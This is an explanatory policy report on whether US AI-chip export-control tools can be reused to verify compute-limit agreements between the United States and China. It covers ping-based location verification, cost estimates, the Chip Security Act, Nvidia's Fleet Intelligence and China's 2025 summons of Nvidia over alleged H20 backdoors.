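# Reusing chip export-control tools to verify AI agreements between rival states

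## Chip denial, mutual verification and the difference between them

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and since 2022 it has built up a set of tools to enforce the restrictions. Officials visit buyers to check that exported goods are where they should be, chipmakers keep records of their sales, and cloud companies check who is renting their machines. Engineers have also worked out ways to confirm where a chip is after it leaves the factory. Separately, researchers have studied how the US and China could check on each other if they ever agreed to limit the computing used for AI. Both enforcing export controls and verifying an agreement depend on knowing where chips are and what people do with them. Whether the export-control tools could also be used to verify an agreement depends partly on engineering and partly on whether China, after years as their target,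 would agree to them.

### AI chips and why governments can count them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Training a model, such as the one behind a chatbot, means repeatedly adjusting billions of stored numbers until the model's outputs improve, and nearly all of that work is arithmetic. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two decimal numbers, for example, is one FLOP. The American company Nvidia is the best-known seller of AI chips. Google designs its own, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer.

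Developers need data and algorithms as well as chips, but both are hard for an inspector to track because they are information. Anyone can copy a dataset in hours, and a better training method may fit in a few pages or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. Even if an inspector watches a company delete one copy, others may remain.

Chips are physical objects that are hard to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading designs, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and three firms supply nearly all of the specialised memory. Each chip can carry a serial number. Large groups of chips also need a lot of electricity. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 30,000 chips draw about 42 megawatts, which requires a substantial building and a large grid connection. Counting chips is still difficult because a server fits in a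 crate, and smugglers have moved many chips past American controls. A party's hidden capacity is the chips or data centres that it has not declared and that the other parties do not know of.

### What the American controls are for

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send China the most capable AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. BIS cited weapons development, military planning and human rights abuses. Officials also speak openly of keeping a lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, has argued that the lead of American laboratories is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters story on AsiaOne, 2026).

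The rules have changed many times since 2022. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence as of November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's best. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to reach chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. This matters for verification because American sales records and licence conditions apply to American products, so the more China relies on its own chips, the smaller the share of Chinese computing they cover.

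### Denial and mutual verification

A denial tool is a rule, record or device that one state uses to keep another from getting or using AI chips. Mutual verification means procedures that let each party to an agreement check that the others comply, on terms they have all accepted. In the literature, the Prover is the state that shows it complies, and the Verifier is the state that checks. Each state has both roles in a reciprocal agreement.

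The same device can serve chip denial or mutual verification, depending on the arrangement around it. For example, a method that reports which country a chip is in can be used for denial by running it on American chips sold abroad. The results go to the seller or to Washington, and a bad result may end a customer's supply. The customer gains nothing from the method's accuracy and may gain from defeating it. Under mutual verification, the method would have to cover chips in Virginia and Texas as well as those in Inner Mongolia, including Chinese-made chips. Beijing would have some reason to want it to work, because Beijing would also rely on it to check American conduct. Both governments would still have a motive to cheat if they thought they could get away with it.

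Verifying an agreement also requires a higher standard of proof than export control does. An export official can refuse a licence on suspicion, and if the refusal is mistaken, the exporter loses a sale. A Verifier that wrongly accuses a Prover may bring down the agreement, so it needs evidence that can withstand the Prover's objections and that it can preferably show to third countries.

People who have thought about reuse tend towards one of three positions:

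- Adapt the denial tools. They exist, or nearly do, and rewriting the terms on which they operate would take less time than starting again.
- Reject them because of their origin. A rival will assume that any device designed to constrain it still does so, whatever the new terms say.
- Build separate tools, which both sides design or at least inspect from the start, and leave export enforcement to its own machinery.

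### What verifying a compute limit involves

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on computing for AI. Negotiators could cap the total number of operations in a single training run, or the number or speed of the chips a party may hold. Verifying the limit means finding existing chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and checking what the chips compute.

A calculation shows how much the first two can do. It uses a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so the calculation assumes that they achieve 40% of the peak. The run uses 10^26 FLOP, the level above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report to the government.

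- One chip in one day: 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.
- The whole run: 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.
- Spread over 100 days: about 29,000 chips.

The result depends on the assumptions. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed. A developer who trains in an 8-bit format, which roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, might need only half as many.

Even if the Verifier knew for certain where all 29,000 chips were, it could establish that the run was possible but not whether it took place. The chips could instead have spent the same 100 days on ten runs of 10^25 FLOP, each well under a ceiling of 10^26, or on answering customers' questions. They would have been in the same building in every case, and the ten smaller runs would have used about as much electricity as the large one. To tell these cases apart, the Verifier needs evidence about the computation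 itself, such as logs it has reason to trust, measurements of traffic between the chips, or attestation (a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs).

A limit on how many chips each party may hold avoids some of this difficulty, because finding and tracking chips would be nearly enough to check it. But a party allowed only 10,000 of these chips could still finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 290 days, so the limit would only delay the run.

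The same calculation shows how thorough the search for hidden capacity has to be. With 5,000 undeclared chips, the run would take about nineteen months. A Verifier therefore only needs confidence that any chips it has missed are too few to finish a forbidden run in a useful time. The number it can miss depends on the ceiling and on how fast the field is advancing.

### Five questions for each case

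A tool that measures the right thing may look promising for verification but still be useless because of who operates it. Five questions separate what a tool measures from who operates it, and they apply equally to chip controls, older arms control and new designs.

- What does the tool measure? A chip's location, its owner, the name of a renter and the size of a training run are different facts, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.
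- Who runs it? The operator may be a company, one of the two governments, an international body or the two sides jointly.
- Who sees the data? The operator may keep the raw readings to itself, pass them to its government, or release only a verdict.
- Do both sides submit? A check that runs only on Chinese data centres gives China no assurance about American ones.
- What else can it do? A device that reports a chip's position might also carry a backdoor, meaning a hidden way for an outsider to reach or control the chip, or a kill switch, which would let an outsider disable it remotely. An inspector may collect more than the agreement allows.

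The third and fifth questions raise what arms control scholars call the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also expose secrets or targets. A complete list of data centres, with addresses and chip counts, would do much to verify a limit on holdings. But it would also show a rival how far ahead or behind it was, and would serve as a target list in a war. Detailed training logs could reveal methods that took a company years to develop. If the Verifier needs more information than the Prover can safely reveal, they cannot reach a deal, even when both governments want the limit. Better equipment can sometimes solve this by confirming compliance while disclosing little else.

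Even talks involve the trade-off. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defend AI safety talks as a way to give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a fair argument to make to an American audience, but a Chinese official could take it as a reason to say less.

### The US-China talks of 2026

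The two governments are discussing AI, but nothing as ambitious as a compute limit. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry regards a session during the September trade consultations in the US as the first dialogue. Xi made a state visit to Washington within days, after which both governments announced a standing dialogue and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents.

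The two governments described the dialogue in slightly different words. The White House called it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and said both sides had agreed to the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026, which quotes both texts). Both texts give its purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by" November, while the Chinese government said "in" November.

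The incident channel is still poorly defined. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Even a fully defined channel would not be verification in the sense above, because each government would report on itself and the other would have no agreed way to check those reports.

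When Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November, he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both men favoured "minimum guardrails", but he also conceded that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The most concrete result, which Bessent reported the next day, was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use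 AI. Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and counting chips would not help anyone check it.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have held the round alongside the summit, or may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. The Reuters story on AsiaOne about Bessent's account of the trip mentions no separate session, but the story is short, so the omission is weak evidence.

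There is no sign that a compute limit is under negotiation. None of the AI measures that the two governments have announced limits compute, and the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan). Chip controls do not appear to be under negotiation either. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026), reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept them off the agenda of the September talks. It adds that the two sides had yet to settle who decides when an incident is serious enough to report, and that China was insisting on reciprocity. Trump and Xi expect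 to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

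## Location checks on AI chips

Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale, from an inspector's visit to an automated check. American lawmakers became interested in it because of smuggling. A chip sold abroad may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with the chip researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators have uncovered. If it is roughly right and the chips were about as fast as an H100, they could complete about fifteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP in parallel in 100 days. A Verifier would want to find smuggled chips as much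 as BIS does.

### How a timed message limits distance

Ping-based location verification relies on the time a signal takes to travel. It needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a secret key stored inside the chip. One check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a message containing a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signed reply back.
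3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which only that chip's key could have produced.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing a reply in advance. The signature, a simple form of attestation, prevents a computer nearer the server from answering in the chip's place, as long as the key stays secret.

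The conversion uses one formula:

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message and the reply each cover the distance once, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km between the server and the chip. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, and this reading alone does not show which.

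Delaying the reply does not help a smuggler. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that extra delay only widens the area where the chip might be. Ten milliseconds of added delay would widen the 500 km circle around Singapore to 1,500 km. To appear closer than it is, a chip would have to get its reply back faster than the signal can travel.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried the method on measured network times. It assumed that the nearest landmark server was in Osaka. Messages from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds each way, which puts a chip there at most 933 km from Osaka and outside China. (The circle also includes part of North Korea, but IAPS thought such a quick reply from there was implausible.) Messages from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds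 each way, giving a circle with a radius of 4,848 km that covers Japan and most of China. The check therefore fails to confirm that the smuggled chip in this example is somewhere permitted, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in China, so an investigator has to find out why the check failed.

### Weaknesses

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a message that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York via Stockholm and Munich, although the two cities are only about 7,500 km apart. It also reports that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. By the formula, 356 milliseconds gives a circle with a radius of 35,600 km, which covers the whole Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. An honest owner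 with a bad connection can therefore fail the check.

The fibre speed is also an assumption, and a well-equipped cheater might have a faster link. No signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so using that figure closes the loophole, but it makes the radius of every circle half as large again. For the Tokyo chip, the circle around Osaka would have a radius of about 1,400 km and reach the Chinese coast, so the check could no longer show that a chip legally in Tokyo was outside China. From trials with real network times, IAPS estimated that using the vacuum speed might fail to clear properly located chips more than half the time. Putting landmark servers closer to the chips would help.

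Ping-based location checks have weaknesses beyond timing. Someone who takes over a landmark server can falsify its measurements. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* notes that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. The paper proposes recognising each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware, and its prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that a chip must be switched on and connected to respond, so pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

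### CSET's comparison of methods

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published a detailed assessment in September 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judges methods on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The authors considered five kinds:

- physical inspections, in which someone goes to the site
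- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which covers satellite positioning (GPS), inference from the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise says that none of the others is secure enough, and that some are also not verifiable or accurate enough. Pings are therefore the only acceptable form of geolocation, although they are also the least precise. IAPS estimates that GPS is accurate to about 3 to 100 metres, network inference to 50 to 500 metres, and timing methods such as pings to 10 to 1,000 km. But GPS signals are easy to fake and often cannot reach the inside of a data centre. Accuracy to within a few hundred kilometres is also usually enough to check that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China.

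To choose between the two remaining methods, pings and inspections, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings. With so many scenarios, the ranking probably does not depend on a single favorable assumption about prices. The ranking is weaker evidence of how hard smugglers would work to beat the system, and Feldgoise says it is unknowable how much smuggling the added costs would deter. CSET recommends a ping system with a few inspections to follow up leads.

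The CSET report concludes that location verification would be possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that it would give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the shortcomings limit its net value and have had too little attention. An export agency can use leads because it has informants, trade data and criminal investigators to follow them up, but leads fall well short of the proof a Verifier needs.

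CSET's advice on who should run the system is more relevant to reuse. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is elsewhere, even after the chip changes hands several times. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could do that job. Whoever does it, CSET wants a BIS-certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A chipmaker that ran them would be reporting on its own customers. At first, companies could choose any method that meets the four criteria, and BIS could mandate specific methods after a testing period.

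### Cost estimates and objections

IAPS was much more optimistic in 2024. It estimated that several dozen landmark servers would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries, and that the system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, fifty servers would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, which is under $1 million except near the top of the range.

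Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is a large increase, but each server would still cost only about as much per year as one advanced chip. Staffing may be the bigger obstacle, because someone has to investigate each chip that fails to prove its location, and Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

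Parts of the chip industry have fought mandatory tracking, but it has become hard to argue that tracking is impossible. Transformer describes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, and IAPS found that existing Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security modules that could probably support the method after an update to their firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Newsroom America summarises a November 2026 report by MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a backer of the legislation, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. CSET's concern about whether a system that works on cooperative chips will catch many smuggled ones remains unresolved.

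Other objections concern spying. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns for the legislation, replies that ping software would confirm a chip's approximate region without revealing what models it trains or what data it processes. It adds that companies such as Nvidia already collect far more invasive operational data from their customers. That may reassure an American cloud company, but to a foreign government it is closer to an admission that American companies already collect invasive data from the people who use their chips.

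### The Chip Security Act

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", as far as practicable and with techniques feasible on the date of enactment.

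Under the Act, the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. It would not have to choose pings, since periodic on-site audits would also count. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating chips before the auditors came. This objection is sound for audits but applies less to pings, which an operator can send at any hour without warning.

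According to the Center for AI Safety, the bill also contains a clause ruling out kill switches and geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause matters because some supporters of location checks have considered using them to restrict chips as well as locate them. IAPS's 2024 paper discussed "region locking", in which a chip that could not verify its location would shut down or lose some of its capability. If a chip can report its location, a foreign owner has only the firmware developers' word that the chip will never restrict itself based on that location. Chinese authorities have already raised similar suspicions about Nvidia's H20.

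Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that congressional leaders moved in July 2026 to put three China-focused export measures into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The House advanced its version of the bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

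On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he supports including the export measures in the defense bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval the sponsors needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. As of 5 December the Chip Security Act was not law, and its wording could still change. If Congress enacts the committee's deadline this month, the requirement need not take effect until December 2027.

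The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress is considering it in the same defence bill as the tracking requirement, so anyone in Beijing who reads the bill will see location checks as part of the ban.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has started checking chip locations before the law requires it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The free tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and combines the travel times of messages with telemetry, the operating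 data that servers report about themselves (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

Earlier, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The timing of the November announcement was also political. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Scott's committee three days later, and the company also promised a new chief compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

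Fleet Intelligence shows that a chipmaker can deploy location checks widely, but almost every other feature makes it poorly suited to mutual verification. Nvidia runs it, BIS audits the results, and the requirement covers only foreign customers with Nvidia chips. This departs from CSET's advice to use an independent operator. CSET gave that advice for a purely American system, and it matters more between rivals. The telemetry also reveals more than a government needs to disclose to prove where a chip is. Power use, for instance, can show when the chip is busy.

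### Why a treaty needs more than proof of absence

Export enforcement involves checking whether a chip is outside a banned country. Verifying a treaty that limits compute would be much harder, because it would involve checking whether every chip is at a site that its owner has declared.

The 500 km circle around Singapore was enough to show that the chip was not in China, but it also contains Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and every data centre in between. An owner could move 29,000 chips from a declared building to a secret one in the next town, and the ping from Singapore would still show that they were within 500 km. To place a chip within 1 km of a server, the round trip has to take no more than 0.01 milliseconds. The time the chip spends signing its reply counts toward the round trip, so a signing time of one millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius unless the Verifier knows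 the minimum signing time and can safely subtract it.

Combining readings from many landmark servers can produce a better estimate of a chip's location. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error below 10 km where the servers are dense and well placed. But these algorithms partly treat delays as distances, so an owner who can slow some messages more than others can shift the estimated position. A quick reply to a single server avoids this problem because it sets a maximum distance, and added delay can't make the chip seem closer than it is. A more reliable way to prove that a chip is at a declared site is therefore to put a landmark server in the building or next door and require a very quick reply.

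Using location checks to verify an agreement means putting landmark servers on the rival's soil. American export enforcement can avoid this because servers in Japan, South Korea and Singapore are enough to show that many chips are outside China, but those servers could not show which building in Inner Mongolia a chip was in. IAPS warned that the Chinese military could tamper with servers inside China, and a Chinese planner would have the same fear about servers in Virginia or Texas. Each host would also worry that a foreign-controlled computer inside its most valuable data centres might collect more than signal travel times.

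Someone would also have to confirm the landmark server's location. If a party moved the server to a secret site along with the chips, the replies would still arrive within microseconds. Inspectors could seal the server to the building and visit it, or more distant servers could time their messages to it. Distant timing alone would not detect a move across town, so visits seem unavoidable.

Location checks also miss chips outside the system. The Chip Security Act would cover only exported products, and Fleet Intelligence covers only Nvidia's chips. Even a common system for chips from every maker would only confirm the list of chips that each party had declared. An export official knows that a chip with a particular serial number went to a buyer in Malaysia and can investigate if it stops responding, but an inspector relying on declarations would not know to look for a chip that was never listed.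 Finding undeclared chips would depend on other evidence, such as factory records.

A treaty also changes who is likely to cheat. Under export controls, the suspects are buyers and middlemen, and the chipmaker is an American company that answers to American law. The suspect under a treaty could be the chipmaker's own government. Signatures that customers cannot forge may offer little protection against a government that can compel the manufacturer. If Nvidia kept copies of its chips' keys, for example, the US government might order it to produce replies for chips that were somewhere else. The Chinese government could do the same with Huawei.

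In 2024, IAPS classified adversaries by their resources and by how much they minded discovery. It put treaty verification in the hardest class, where attackers have large resources and do not care who finds out, and called for provably secure hardware or software in such cases. This description is right about resources but a little too pessimistic about motives, since a government that wants an agreement to last has good reason to fear exposure.

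False alarms would also be common. If ordinary network trouble caused 1% of 100,000 chips to fail a check, there would be 1,000 failures to explain. When enforcing export controls, BIS can set most such failures aside and pursue the suspicious ones, but a Prover in an agreement between rival states might be unable to explain even a few failures at a sensitive site without letting outsiders in.

One advantage of location checks is that they can reveal very little. A bare ping reveals nothing about a company's models, data or training methods, so location checks are better suited to verifying a limit on chip holdings than a limit on the size of training runs.

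### What a jointly run version would require

CSET's independent operator is a good starting point, but both rival governments would have to certify it and have the right to examine its servers and code. It could hold each side's list of declared sites and normally release only a statement that all listed chips had responded from the right places. Storing both lists centrally, however, would make the operator a target for intelligence services. Each party might instead keep its own list and disclose entries only when a check failed, but the other side would then need proof that nobody had altered the list in the meantime.

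Both sides would also need to trust the keys. Their inspectors could watch American and Chinese factories install keys in new chips and check that no copies left the building. This would not cover the millions of chips already in use, whose makers installed the keys without foreign inspectors present. Hardware fingerprints like those Tee and Happel tested might help if inspectors could record them during a joint visit and recognise the same chips later. The technique would first have to work on far more chips than it has so far, and against a state trying to defeat it. Building new security hardware that both sides trust from the start is a larger project.

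The software on the chip should do nothing except answer timed messages, and neither government should be able to change it alone. An American law against kill switches would not be enough for China, since Congress could repeal it. Chinese engineers would want to inspect the firmware on American chips and approve every update, and American engineers would want the same for Huawei's chips. Chipmakers may resist this, because firmware contains trade secrets and companies often need to fix security flaws quickly.

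The parties would have to agree in advance what happens when a chip does not respond to a location check. They could allow a few days for repairs, then require an explanation, then a visit by inspectors from the other side or the joint operator. Without the visit, a party could keep blaming network faults for the missing responses.

The existing tools would need the least change in third countries. If the US and China agreed to declare the chips their companies run in Malaysia, for example, a Malaysian or international operator could run the landmark servers there. Checking whether the chips had left the country would be close to what Fleet Intelligence already attempts. The checks would have to cover Chinese-made chips too, and Beijing would need the same access to the results as Washington, but neither government would have to allow the other's servers into data centres at home.

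## China's objection to the Nvidia H20 as a tracked chip

China's official reaction to the prospect of tracked American chips offers some direct evidence on whether a rival would refuse a tool built to constrain it. The reaction concerned the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers after the US tightened its export rules in 2023. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). It reportedly ordered 300,000 from TSMC (Deutsche Welle, *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, "After the summons, Nvidia says its chips have no backdoors"). Beijing summoned the company about two weeks after Washington lifted the ban.

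### The summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The CAC wrote that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, and that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

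The CAC did not name the experts or specify the security problems. It also did not directly accuse Nvidia of putting a tracker in the H20, since a company can have a mature technology without installing it. The official English report, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), is more cautious, describing the security risks as alleged.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk, and Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. According to Geopolitechs, fines for such violations would be at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators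 of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons.

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025)). A day later, a commentary under the name of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" (Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*). David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out that the newspaper never printed the piece, which many foreign outlets took as the voice of the leadership. One of the newspaper's younger editors had posted it on the messaging app WeChat, in a chatty style meant to be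 shared widely. The summons is better evidence of policy than the commentary because it was a formal act by a regulator.

### American sources for the accusation

Much of China's case drew on US proposals. Bill Foster, a congressman and trained physicist, had co-sponsored the Chip Security Act that May. He had also advocated remotely preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, according to *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* ("Beware! There are many ways to plant backdoors in chips"), an article in the state-run *Global Times* (Ma and Wu, 2025). A week before the summons, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification to ensure that advanced chips "are not in countries of concern". Geopolitechs thinks the American plans for location checks were the CAC's main reason for getting involved.

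Chinese state media also used American think-tank research as evidence. On 10 August 2025 Yuyuantiantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long article about the H20. Yuyuantiantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) cites by name a report on "on-chip governance" from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The article attributes four functions to on-chip governance:

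- locking, in which a chip stops working if its manufacturer does not renew a licence
- tracking, by ping-based location verification
- monitoring, in which the hardware records training tasks and computing load
- restriction, in which the chip runs only approved code or refuses to work in large clusters.

American supporters of the Chip Security Act describe tracking as a narrow check that can be used on its own, but the Chinese article describes it as one part of a system for controlling other people's chips.

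Yuyuantiantian argued that a backdoor in the H20 seemed feasible because the CNAS report said that many chips on sale, including Nvidia's, already contained much of the necessary hardware. It also inferred that Washington's decision to let the H20 back into China was suspicious, because CNAS had suggested relaxing export controls for companies that adopted the mechanisms, including on sales to "low-risk Chinese customers". The second inference is weak because American officials Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly given another reason, that selling the H20 could help curb Huawei's growth in the Chinese market.

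The article offers no evidence that any H20 contained a backdoor, but it explains why a chip made for one country might attract suspicion. Nvidia sold the H20 almost exclusively to China, so a hidden function that shut it down after 500 hours of use, for example, would hurt almost nobody else. There would be less reason for suspicion if both parties to an agreement used the same verification hardware, because a hidden switch would then endanger American data centres too. Some reason would remain, because a switch that responded only to certain serial numbers could spare those data centres.

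The arguments American advocates use to persuade Congress to support tracking can also support China's objection. Advocates have to show that tracking is easy and that the chips are nearly ready for it. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, stresses that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Chinese officials can read the same sentence as confirmation of what the CAC alleged.

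### Does tracking imply a kill switch?

A chip can help verify its location by signing a reply to a timed message, without being able to shut itself down on command. CAIS Action Fund says that the chip's owner would control the software, and that location data would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

CAIS Action Fund also describes the Chip Security Act as prohibiting kill switches, but the clause it quotes is narrower. It bars reading the Act "as requiring" a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so the Commerce Department could not use the Act to demand a kill switch. The clause would not stop Nvidia from installing one or Congress from requiring one under another law.

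Nvidia also opposes kill switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares them to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that let the government read private communications. Researchers found flaws in the chip that outsiders could exploit, and the government abandoned the project. Nvidia contrasts such hardware with "optional software features, controlled by the user". CAIS Action Fund quotes this line in support of the Act but leaves out the word "optional", which matters because the Act would make location checks compulsory. Nvidia has since moved away from optional software by requiring newer cloud companies overseas to run Fleet Intelligence.

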